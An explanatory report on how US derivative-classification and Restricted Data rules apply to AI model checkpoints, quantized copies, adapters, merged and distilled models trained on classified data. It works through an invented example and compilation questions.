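# Derivative classification of AI model checkpoints, fine-tunes, quantized copies and distilled models

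## The decision to be made and the rules behind it

Under United States secrecy rules, derivative classification means applying an existing classification to new material made from classified information. For example, an analyst who summarizes a Secret report marks the summary Secret. The practice developed around documents, where a reviewer can compare the summary with the report to see what information carried over.

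Derivative classification fits artificial intelligence models badly. A government that holds a classified model will soon hold many other files made from it, such as copies saved partway through training, compressed copies, versions trained further for a particular office, and smaller models trained on its answers. This report calls the classified model the parent and the files made from it its descendants. Someone has to decide whether the parent's classification carries over to each descendant, and they cannot do so by reading the file, because it consists of billions of numbers.

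The governing text is *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Officials and contractors face sanctions under the order if they negligently disclose properly classified information or negligently classify information in violation of the order. A reviewer who marks everything Secret as a precaution could therefore still face sanctions. Neither the order nor the AI guidance its overseers have since issued settles what to do with a model file, so much of the work is distinguishing what the rules require, what experiments show, and what is only inference.

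### How a model and its descendants are made

A language model is in effect a very large formula. Given some text, a computer predicts the next word or word fragment (a "token") by doing multiplication and addition with billions of stored numbers. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. RAND, the policy research organization, says they "encode the core capabilities" of a model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

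Training sets the weights. Developers start from random numbers, or from a model that someone else has published, and repeat one operation many thousands of times. They feed in a batch of text and measure how badly the model predicts each next token. They compute, for every weight, how that error would change if the weight rose a little (the gradient). Then they shift every weight a small distance the other way:

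new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that limits the size of the shifts, and one round of the operation is called a step. A batch that contains a Secret report will change nearly all of the weights at once, each by a tiny amount. Although no single weight holds a sentence of the report, some models can reproduce passages of their training text, which researchers call memorization. After training, a report may be recoverable from the weights almost word for word, or it may have left only a faint statistical trace, and the file looks the same in both cases.

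Developers make descendants in several ways, which differ in what passes from the old file to the new one.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training so that developers can resume after a crash or go back to an earlier state. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It uses the same operation as the original training, usually with far less text, and produces a full new set of weights.

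An adapter is a cheaper substitute for fine-tuning. Developers freeze the base model and train a small, separate set of weights that the computer adds to it at run time. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights (about 67 million numbers), the common low-rank method trains two thin tables of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, which together hold about 262,000 numbers. Multiplying the thin tables gives a correction the same size as the original table. An adapter cannot produce text without a base model. Merging, by contrast, produces a complete model by combining the weights of two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number.

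Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. To convert from 16 bits to 4, the software splits the weights into small groups, records the range of each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. This shrinks the model to roughly a quarter of its size, and it usually behaves much as it did before.

In distillation, developers collect the outputs of one model, the teacher, and train another, the student, to produce similar outputs. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, and it can be smaller and have a different design. Anything it learns from the teacher's training documents must come through the teacher's outputs. Because distillation requires only these outputs, outsiders who can only send a model questions may try to copy it this way.

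### What the order provides

The White House's order sorts classified information into three levels, according to the harm that an official could reasonably expect from its disclosure. The expected harm is damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

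Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs this protection. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials with specific authority may make it, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. In classification by compilation, unclassified items can become classified as a collection when together they reveal something secret that none reveals alone.

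Derivative classification does not require such authority, because someone who had it has already decided to classify the information. The order defines the practice as restating, paraphrasing or incorporating information that is "already classified", or "generating in new form" such information, and then giving the result markings that match its source. It also includes applying a classification guide. Derivative classifiers must have training at least every two years and must put their name or identifier on each decision. They carry the source's markings forward. If there are several sources, they also list them and keep the longest period of classification. For a model trained on thousands of reports, that list amounts to an inventory of the training data, and an agency that kept no inventory will have trouble producing one afterwards.

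The definition ends with the exclusion that "duplication or reproduction of existing classified information is not derivative classification." A photocopy of a Secret report is Secret because it holds the same information, and nobody needs to judge it again. The same should be true of a byte-for-byte copy of a classified weights file. The exclusion is harder to invoke once a technician rounds the weights or trains them further. The reviewer then has to ask whether the new file still restates the classified information or generates it in new form.

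Classification attaches to information, not to the object that carries it. The order's definition of information applies "regardless of its physical form", and its definition of a document covers any recorded information in any medium. A binder, for example, is Secret only because of the pages in it. A weights file can therefore carry classified information just as a report can, even though it is a string of numbers. But a model that came from a Secret computer or project is classified only if it contains or reveals something that an official has classified.

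The order's text can support either answer to whether training on a Secret report counts as "generating in new form" the information in it. Its drafters were describing people who write documents. Training arguably counts because the report goes into the process, the resulting weights depend on it, and a user can sometimes get its text back. On the other hand, the weights depend on every document in the run, and many of those documents leave nothing that anyone could recover. Similarly, an officer who has read a Secret cable on one subject does not make every later memo on other subjects Secret. The definition fits best where someone can point to classified content that the new file would reveal. That is an inference from the wording, and a cautious agency could reasonably presume the opposite until somebody has tested the file.

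The answer also depends on what is secret about the parent. If an official has classified the weights themselves, for example because of what the model can do, a lightly altered copy is close to a restatement of them. If the secret is in the reports, the weights matter only to the extent that they contain it.

Agencies are supposed to spare their staff this kind of reasoning by writing classification guides. With a good guide, a derivative classifier can look up the answer. In the guide, an original classification authority (the order's term for an official who may make the initial decision to classify information) lists which elements of a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. An official must approve the guide personally and in writing. That official must have authority to classify at the highest level in the guide, and must either run the program or be the agency's senior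 official for classification.

An employee or contractor without original classification authority may produce something that no source marking or guide covers but that he or she believes needs classifying. That person must protect it as the order prescribes and send it promptly to the agency with authority over the subject, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An engineer who has made an unfamiliar kind of model file and can find no instruction about it can use this procedure.

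Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons and related information, falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the executive order does not override.

### Why agencies now face the question

Commercial models already run on classified machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine, and its planned uses include the study of plutonium aging. Some of that work presumably involves Restricted Data, in which case the Atomic Energy Act would bear on any model that the laboratories later trained with it. Los Alamos did not mention further training in its announcement.

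The Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, has since gone further. Its press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which DefenseScoop (2026) covered on May 1, 2026, lists eight companies that will deploy their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, whose models the military had been using on such networks, was absent after a contract dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September. Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", whoever made it. Using many models, and replacing each as the field advances, also means more files for a reviewer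 to track if the department begins to train its own versions.

So far, though, most of this is use rather than training, which makes a large difference for classification. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the method that government suppliers favor, retrieval-augmented generation. An analyst types a question, and software searches a secure library that holds only documents the analyst may see. The software passes the relevant documents to a commercial model on secure servers, which uses them to write an answer. Many such systems delete the exchange when the session ends. The model's weights do not change, so it retains nothing from the documents, however many Secret reports it processes, although its answers may well be classified.

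Training on the documents would end that separation, and in March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing it. Under the plan, AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Intelligence such as surveillance reports "could become embedded into the models themselves", according to the story as quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the companies would pair a copy of a model with the classified data inside an accredited data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intended to test the models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite imagery. Earlier contracts had covered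 only older computer vision models and commercially available data.

Keeping ownership of the data settles who controls the reports, but not the status of the trained copy or of what engineers then make from it.

A classification level would not solve every problem with such a model either. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, saw little risk of the information reaching the public, since the models would be for military use only. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the danger is within the department: if many offices share one model, people without the right clearance could draw out information meant for others. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares government files for AI systems, told German that if every analyst's assistant has all of an agency's secrets in it, "compartmentalization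 goes out the window." An analyst working on Iraq should not be reading reports from covert sources on Chinese weapons, even if those reports are classified at the same level as the ones on Iraq.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies for their missions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It also directs them to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. Adapting an open model often means fine-tuning it, compressing it or training a smaller one from it. An agency that does this with classified data will produce files whose classification status is uncertain.

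### How little the guidance covers

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees how agencies carry out the executive order. On March 30, 2026, it issued Notice 2026-01 on the responsible use of AI with classified information and controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below the classified levels (ISOO, 2026). The notice's firmest provision bars agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any other environment not accredited for such information. Agencies should also have their information security, technology and classification staff jointly assess any AI system before allowing classified information on it.

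The notice then distinguishes "open" AI systems, which take in new data and may update their "internal parameters" (weights) as a result, from "closed" ones, whose behavior stays fixed until a developer changes it. It does not address whether the weights of an accredited open system become Secret once the system has updated them using Secret reports. It refers agencies back to the executive order and its implementing regulations.

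ISOO does not appear to have returned to the subject. By early December 2026, it had listed nine notices issued after that one. Their titles cover topics such as declassification, security equipment, controlled unclassified information and generating lock combinations, and none mentions AI.

The second version of the Defense Department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* is dated July 14, 2025. According to its statement of scope, the guide "does not delve into classification differences" (DoD, 2025). The one exception is that systems in missions involving Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence, must follow existing Defense Department and intelligence community policies. Elsewhere the guide advises system owners to manage risk according to the classification level of the data and the system, so owners need to know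 that level before they use the guide. They must also rate how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, but that rating governs the system's security controls and does not replace a classification decision.

In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an Air Force system that uses AI to manage classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. Hundreds of officials now make those decisions, and an Air Force notice described their tools as outdated and their error rates as high. The system could make a ruling on model weights much easier to find, but someone would still have to make the ruling.

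Intelligence agencies and the Energy Department can issue instructions to their own staff, and these need not be public. A reviewer in either place should check with the local classification office before relying on the executive order alone. At the Energy Department, the reviewer should ask specifically about Restricted Data.

A simple rule circulating in the industry is that AI models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification," as the technology contractor Everforth ECS asserts on its website. That may be a sensible default for a model newly trained on Secret reports, but as a general rule it is a vendor's assertion and has no authority. It also doesn't distinguish a model that can reproduce a report from one that retains nothing of it, or cover models two or three generations later, such as a small model trained on the answers of a larger one.

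### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. An agency takes an unclassified, open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 70 billion parameters and trains it for 20,000 more steps in an accredited data center. The training text is all unclassified for the first 12,000 steps, then a mix that includes Secret reports for the last 8,000. The agency saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for a total of 20, the last of which is the final model.

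Engineers then make four more things from the final model. They produce a 4-bit copy that fits on cheaper hardware. They train an adapter on new data, with the final weights frozen. They average the final weights with those of another model of the same design to make a merged model. They also train an 8-billion-parameter student on 2 million of the final model's answers.

| File | Approximate size | Path from the Secret reports to the file |
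|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints at steps 1,000 to 12,000 | 140 GB each | None: training had not yet reached the reports |
| Checkpoints at steps 13,000 to 19,000 | 140 GB each | Between 1,000 and 7,000 steps on the mix |
| Final model, step 20,000 | 140 GB | 8,000 steps on the mix |
| 4-bit copy | 35 GB | Through the final weights, after rounding |
| Adapter | Usually under 1 GB | Through the frozen weights, which shape every gradient in the adapter's training |
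| Merged model | 140 GB | Through the final weights, averaged with others |
| Student | 16 GB | Through the 2 million answers only |

The sizes assume two bytes per weight, except in the 4-bit copy, which uses half a byte per weight. The 4-bit figure excludes a small overhead for the rounding scales. All 20 full checkpoints total 2.8 terabytes.

The final model descends from the first 12 checkpoints, which predate any contact with classified text. An agency that marks the whole training folder Secret will mark them Secret too. At the other end of the table, the student's developers may never have handled a Secret report or a classified weights file, and could truthfully describe their training data as a set of questions and answers.

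The reviewer knows at the start that the reports are marked Secret, but no original classification authority has yet made any decision about the model itself.

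## Establishing why the parent model is classified

The reviewer in the invented example has to establish why the parent model is classified before asking whether the 4-bit copy or the student looks safe, because a descendant can inherit only what made its parent classified. If the parent is classified because of what it can do, a descendant that can do the same thing may still be classified, even if it has lost every trace of the Secret reports.

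A Secret marking on a parent model gives the classification level but not the reason, which should appear nearby. Under the White House's order, an official who makes an original classification decision must add a concise reason that cites one or more of the categories in section 1.4. A derivative classifier instead names a source document or a classification guide on a "Derived From" line. If that line lists intelligence reports, the parent was probably classified because of its training data. If it names a guide, the reviewer can look up the entry, which may concern something other than training data.

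### Four grounds for classifying a model

The weights may hold classified training data. If the final model can reproduce a Secret report, the report is the source document and the weights file is new material derived from it. The file takes its classification level from the report, and no original classification authority has to act. Agencies normally mark which portions of a document are classified, but nobody can do that with a weights file, because each report slightly altered billions of numbers. If the model retained even one Top Secret report, the whole file would therefore be Top Secret. Classification on this ground depends on whether the model retained classified information, and a reviewer can wrongly conclude that it did or that it did not.

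An official may instead have classified the model's capability. The categories in section 1.4 include cryptology, intelligence methods, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security. Suppose a model can reliably break the encryption on a foreign army's radios. The agency would want to hide this even if it had trained the model only on public textbooks, because the army would change its radios if it found out. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a manual for officials who make such decisions, lists relevant questions, including what the system does better, faster or cheaper than anything like it, whether other nations have matched it, and whether stating its performance would help an enemy plan countermeasures.

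A guide could classify the fact that "we can read these radios" without mentioning the weights of the model that reads them. Usually the weights should be classified too, because anyone who obtained them could run them and discover the capability. The manual has a similar test for hardware, which officials may classify if it reveals classified information or if someone could exploit it to reveal that information. But a derivative classifier cannot classify a model just because it seems alarmingly good, since someone with original classification authority must first have classified the capability.

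The training method may also be secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. It cites evidence that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A good technique can therefore be worth hiding even if the model it produced is unremarkable. The paper treats techniques and weights as separate assets, which an organization might reasonably protect to different degrees. A footnote adds that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create them.

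How much the weights reveal depends on the technique. A weights file shows how many tables of numbers the model has and what shape they are, so it would expose an unusual design. It does not record the order in which developers fed in the documents or the learning rate they used. If the secret is a training detail of this kind, the agency may be able to classify the training code and notes and leave the weights unclassified. The Defense Department's manual similarly states that, for equipment, officials can often confine the classified information to the accompanying documentation.

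Finally, the model's link to a mission or customer may be classified. The manual gives the example of common integrated circuits that control frequencies. The circuits are unclassified, but their presence in a particular product can reveal something secret about it. Intelligence agencies also normally classify contracts that would reveal their specific interests and expertise. An open model that an agency has trained further on the dialect of one province could reveal to an adversary that the agency is interested in that province. Before clearing anything, the reviewer has to know where the link appears. In some cases it is only in a file name, a purchase order or the model's standing instructions, and removing it leaves an ordinary model. In others it shows in the model's behavior, such as unusual fluency in the jargon of one foreign ministry.

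A model can be classified on several grounds, and compilation may be another. Some of these grounds may no longer apply to a descendant while others still do, so a reviewer should record each one separately.

### Two cases that leave the weights unclassified

Storing an unclassified model on a classified network does not classify its weights. When Los Alamos put OpenAI's o3 on a classified supercomputer, the move added no classified information to the weights. Under the Department of Defense's manual, hardware need not be classified simply because it is part of a classified effort, and officials cannot classify an unmodified commercial item even if it becomes an integral part of a classified product. These rules are about hardware, so applying them to weights is an inference, but the reasoning carries over well because the same information is still sold outside the classified network.

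The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification* contains a comparable rule for federal contractors' email. If a message on a classified system has a Secret attachment but no classified text, it carries the attachment's marking, but it is a transmittal document, not a derivatively classified one. Similarly, the prompts and answers stored around a model on a classified network may be Secret while the weights are not. Security staff may still refuse to let a drive containing the model leave the building, so an engineer who needs the model elsewhere would do better to download a fresh copy from the publisher.

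The Defense Department's rule on commercial items has an exception for items modified "in a particular way to make them perform differently." Fine-tuning is such a modification. It does not make the model classified, but the reviewer can no longer settle the question with the rule alone and has to work through the four grounds.

A classified test result about an unclassified model does not classify the model's weights. The best current example comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and required them to set the threshold at which a model counts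 as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, and the agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

These tests cover commercial models, which developers can voluntarily give the government access to for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies in September to obtain the framework that governs this access. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes the benchmarks and thresholds as classified and the framework as unclassified. The White House has withheld the framework anyway (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A reviewer should therefore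 not treat official silence as a sign of classification.

If the NSA found that a model already on public sale could take over a common type of industrial controller, the test questions, the score and even the statement that the model passed might all be Secret. But the finding would not change the weights, which the company made for its own customers. To restrict the model, the government would have to use other powers, such as export controls, which limit who may receive a model without classifying its weights. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department issued a directive under export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended two of its models worldwide within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

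The separation between a model and its classified assessment could fail if the developer trains the next version on the assessment's test questions or recorded failures. That version could then contain classified training data, even though its predecessor contained none.

### The four conditions and the question of control

Capability, method and mission links all require an original classification decision. Section 1.1(a) of the White House's order allows one only if four conditions hold:

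1. An original classification authority is making the decision.
2. The information is owned by, produced by or for, or under the control of the United States Government.
3. It falls within at least one of the eight categories in section 1.4.
4. The authority determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The Department of Defense also requires that no other authority has already classified the information, and has its officials check an index of existing guides first.

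In the invented example, an official who wanted to classify the final model's capability would have to describe a particular harm. Saying that the model is powerful would not be enough, but saying that an adversary who learned of the capability would change its radios might be. The final model meets the second condition because the agency produced the new weights, even though it started from someone else's. The open-weight model it downloaded does not, because the publisher made that file for the public, and having a copy on a government computer does not give the government meaningful control of it. The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, so an agency could not classify a model merely to keep a rival supplier from studying it.

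The second condition also matters for derivative classification, because the order includes it in the definition of "information". It becomes important when someone outside the government makes the descendant.

If a company trains a student for an agency under contract, the student is "produced for" the government and qualifies. It is less clear whether a student qualifies if a contractor builds it on its own initiative. The Code of Federal Regulations then sets two requirements for classifying the student. It must incorporate classified information that the government gave the contractor access to, and the government must wholly or partly own it, control it, or have had it produced. Suppose engineers at a defense company saved some of the final model's Secret answers and trained a commercial student on them. The student meets the access requirement if it retains those answers. The company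 would say that it owns the student, and the agency would reply that the Secret content was never the company's. The agency has the better argument about the content but would have more trouble claiming the rest of the model.

Suppose a foreign laboratory obtains a leaked copy of the final model and trains a student on its answers. The United States did not commission the student and does not own or control it, so no American official could classify it for being good at breaking codes. But if the student can recite a Secret report, that text remains classified, because unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information. In practice, this binds only people whom the order covers, such as federal employees and contractors. The laboratory can publish the student on the open internet, but if a contractor's employee downloads it and the contractor recognizes the text, the contractor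 has to report a spill.

Controlling access to the teacher is a poor basis for claiming control of the information in every student. The order does not define "control", so an agency could argue this, but the condition would then exclude almost nothing. The agency can still classify its own conclusion that the foreign student copies a Secret American model, because the government produced that conclusion. If an allied government builds a student and hands it over in confidence, the model counts as foreign government information, which agencies must protect at least as strictly as the ally requires.

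### How Restricted Data differs

If any of the reports concern nuclear weapons, the reviewer may be working under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy (42 U.S.C. 2014(y), in *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*, 1982). The definition applies regardless of who owns or produced the data. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

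The detailed rules are in part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it, whereas under the executive order new information is unclassified until an official decides otherwise. The director considers, among other things, whether publication would help someone build a weapon and whether the facts are already so widely known that secrecy would look foolish. If significant doubt about the need to classify remains, the director cannot classify the information.

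The subject of the training data therefore matters. The rules presume that basic physics and the ordinary properties of plutonium at standard temperature and pressure are unclassified, but that material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are Restricted Data if they are useful mainly for weapons work. Two models trained on plutonium research could thus be classified differently. The reviewer may not be entitled to decide the classification, because only a specially trained Restricted Data derivative classifier may mark material that contains such data, and that person needs separate authority to declassify it.

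Information classified under the executive order cannot stay classified indefinitely, but Restricted Data never expires automatically. It remains Restricted Data until the government determines that it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security" (*Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, 42 U.S.C. 2162).

The statute's wording has led to a long dispute over whether nuclear information is "born secret" even when a private person produces it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data*, those who think it is rely on the statute's phrase "all data". Critics object that stopping a private person from publishing their own work is a prior restraint on speech, which the First Amendment strongly disfavors. According to the companion entry *Born secret*, the best-known test was *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979. The government tried to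 stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had assembled from unclassified sources. The court dismissed the case as moot without settling the question.

Suppose that a private company trains a model only on published physics, and the model combines what it has learned into a workable design for a weapon component. On the broad reading of the Atomic Energy Act, that design is Restricted Data from the moment the model produces it. The Code of Federal Regulations has a more cautious procedure for privately generated information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it, in writing, and the department must then announce in the Federal Register that it has made a determination, though it need not reveal the details. This suggests that the company's weights would not become Restricted Data unless one of those officials decided to classify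 them. But a regulation cannot narrow a statute, so a government lawyer could still argue that the data was restricted all along.

In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule under which the regulations in part 1045 would expire five years after July 13, 2026, unless the department extends them. The department reserved the right to withdraw the rule if it received significant adverse comments. The Atomic Energy Act would remain in force either way.

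### What to do when no guide covers the model

An agency that has never trained a model on Secret reports probably has no entry for one in its classification guide. In that case, three provisions of the White House's order seem to conflict. Section 1.1(b) bars officials from classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need to. Section 1.2(c) requires the lower level if the doubt is only about the level. Under the 30-day referral procedure in section 1.3(e), an engineer who believes that a file needs classifying must protect it while awaiting a decision.

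Section 1.1(b) is a standard for the official who decides whether to classify information. An engineer who doubts that a model needs to be classified therefore cannot rely on that standard to treat the model as unclassified and email it to a friend at a university. Protecting the model for 30 days keeps the decision open, because the agency can still release it on day 31 but could not recall it once someone had published it. On this reading, the provisions do not conflict, because they apply to different people at different times.

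Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors working outside a classified contract mark material awaiting a classification decision "CLASSIFICATION DETERMINATION PENDING" and add the level at which to protect it. The nuclear rules have a longer timetable. An agency's Restricted Data official sends the material to the Energy Department's Office of Classification, which has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers it and 90 days from receipt to report a new determination. Meanwhile, the agency must protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data.

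The 30-day procedure can still lead to classification by default. The duty applies only when someone believes that the information needs classifying, and a vague unease about AI does not meet that test. An engineer who refers the whole training folder, including the 12 checkpoints that came before any Secret report, is asking the agency to decide something that the training records could probably settle. The order also does not specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If the engineer goes on protecting the model for a year, it is in effect classified, though no official has decided that it should be. Releasing it would be worse, since the engineer has no authority to settle the matter. The practical course is to keep protecting it, record the missed deadline and take the matter to the agency's senior official for classification.

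Doubt about the facts is a harder problem. Suppose that on day 30 the tests of the final model are inconclusive because it has not reproduced a Secret report, but nobody is sure that it can't. Section 1.1(b) concerns doubt about the need to classify information, whereas the doubt here is about whether the file contains reports that clearly need protection. An official could stretch the provision to cover both kinds of doubt and release the model, but the narrower reading fits the words better and supports treating the model as Secret until someone runs a better test. Section 1.2(c) would not lower the level to Confidential either, because the reports' level is not in doubt. Section 1.1(b) does apply directly to the capability ground, so if the official cannot decide whether disclosing what the model can do would cause harm, the capability stays unclassified.

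In the invented example, the training data is the only ground with any support so far. The reviewer should refer the final model on that basis and ask the official to rule on the other three grounds at the same time, preferably in a form that can go into a guide. The rulings could change how files that look harmless are classified. For instance, the first 12 checkpoints hold no Secret text, but if the training method is classified and the agency used it from the start, they may reveal as much about the method as the final model does.

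Each column in the table below assumes that the ground in its heading is the reason the final model's weights are classified. The entries are inferences from the rules and from how developers make each kind of file, and tests of a particular file could prove them wrong. The adapter's row covers the adapter alone, without the final model it needs to run.

| Descendant | Training data | Capability | Training method | Link to a mission or customer |
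|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Checkpoints before the Secret reports | Unlikely | Depends on how early the capability appeared | Likely, if in use from the start | Depends on what the file reveals |
| Checkpoints after training on the reports began | Depends on what each retained | Depends on how well each performs | Likely | Likely |
| 4-bit copy | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
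| Fine-tuned version | Depends on what it still retains | Depends on how well it performs | Depends on what an expert could infer | Depends on its new purpose |
| Adapter | Depends on what it picked up in training | Unlikely | Unlikely | Depends on its purpose |
| Merged model | Depends on what survived the averaging | Depends on how well it performs | Depends on what an expert could infer | Depends on what the file reveals |
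| Student | Depends on what the teacher's answers disclosed | Depends on how well it performs | Unlikely | Depends on what its answers reveal |

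## Deciding whether a model is classified by compilation

The first 12 checkpoints in the invented example predate the Secret reports, so they cannot contain any of the reports' text. They could still be classified by compilation, because training combines millions of documents in one file and a user can ask questions that span all of them.

### The test and who may apply it

Under Section 1.7(e) of the White House's order, a compilation of unclassified items can be classified only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. Those standards include the four conditions for any original classification decision, so an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

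Suppose a depot publishes its truck departures, and a county publishes the nights when it closes a bridge. Neither schedule is secret, but together they might show which nights the depot moves missiles. An official could state that relationship in one sentence and explain how a saboteur would use it. This is also a good rough check for a model, because if nobody can write such a sentence about it, there is nothing to classify by compilation.

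The Department of Defense's manual warns officials not to classify a compilation merely because it puts a significant amount of information in one place, so a collection of ten million unclassified documents does not qualify on size alone.

Section 1.7(e) covers only items that are individually unclassified, but under the manual, items classified at one level may also become classified at a higher level in combination. The final model in the example was trained on Secret reports for 8,000 steps and might be able to output a Top Secret relationship that appears in none of them. Only an official with Top Secret authority could decide to raise the classification to that level.

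Under the manual, an original classification authority makes compilation decisions and must record them in the classification guide clearly enough for a derivative classifier to apply them. If a decision cannot wait for a new edition, the official may sign an interim memorandum but must add its contents to the guide within a year.

*Classification prohibitions and limitations*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), describes a compilation ruling as a derivative action "based upon existing original classification guidance." It requires referral to an original classification authority if the compilation reveals a new aspect of information that meets the criteria for classification. An engineer marking a file may therefore apply a compilation entry only if it is already in a guide.

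An engineer who notices that a checkpoint can produce text describing a worrying relationship should protect the file and refer it under the 30-day procedure. The referral should state the relationship and list its source documents, because an official can do little with a general report that the model seems to reveal too much. The engineer should write the referral on a classified system because the description of the relationship may itself be Secret.

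In a binder classified by compilation, every paragraph may be marked (U), for unclassified, while the cover is marked Secret. eCFR's *Identification and Markings* therefore requires clear instructions with the compilation, explaining when the portions are classified together and when they are not. If the information can't be marked, the same rules require its originator to give holders written instructions for protecting it, which seems the natural solution for a weights file.

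Authorized holders who think a ruling is wrong can challenge it within the agency. A panel of experts and senior officials decides appeals, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

### What the compilation is when the file is a model

The order does not settle what an official should examine when a model was trained only on unclassified documents. The compilation could be the training set, the weights, or only particular answers. ISOO's March 2026 notice on AI does not mention compilation.

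The training set fits the wording best because the documents are clearly items of information, somebody gathered them, and an official can read them. If the collection is classified, the weights look like new material derived from it, and every checkpoint trained on it would inherit the classification by default. But the model may not have learned the relationship that made the collection classified. The official would then be classifying the weights for a relationship that an analyst could find in the documents but not in the weights. The official also could not examine everything that went into the model, because the publisher of the original open-weight model chose most of the text, and the agency may never have seen it.

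The argument for applying the test to the weights is that they are what an adversary would steal, but their individual items are hard to identify. If the items are the billions of numbers, the second condition rules nothing out, because no single number reveals anything. The condition makes sense only if the items are the documents and the weights are the result of combining them. An official taking this view would ask whether someone with the weights could extract the relationship from them.

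Classifying only particular answers has a practical advantage, since a person can read and mark each one. The marking rules treat databases similarly. A page generated by a query carries the marking of its contents if the system can determine it. Otherwise, the page carries the highest classification level in the database, and nobody may use it as a source for derivative classification. However, a database that can return Secret results is itself classified, and it is hard to see why a model should be different.

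Looking only at a model's answers works better when the user supplies the information being combined. If an analyst pastes a truck schedule and a list of bridge closures into a prompt, the compilation happens in the conversation, and the answer may be Secret even though the model's weights contain neither document.

The most defensible approach is probably to treat the documents as the items, and to classify the weights if a user can recover the relationship from them without supplying the pieces. This is an inference from the wording. A cautious agency could instead start from the training set and presume that the weights reveal whatever the collection reveals until tests show otherwise. That presumption is more reasonable if models often make such connections.

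### How well models connect scattered facts

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments closest to the compilation test. In *Connecting the Dots*, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on distances and directions between known cities and hidden places with names such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one. One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a large circle on the globe, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which is correct, so identifying the city requires combining the distances.

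The model trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, with some noise in the distances. The researchers then asked it to identify each city, without including any of the examples in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. Across 10 trained copies, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about local food, giving the right option an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighboring countries.

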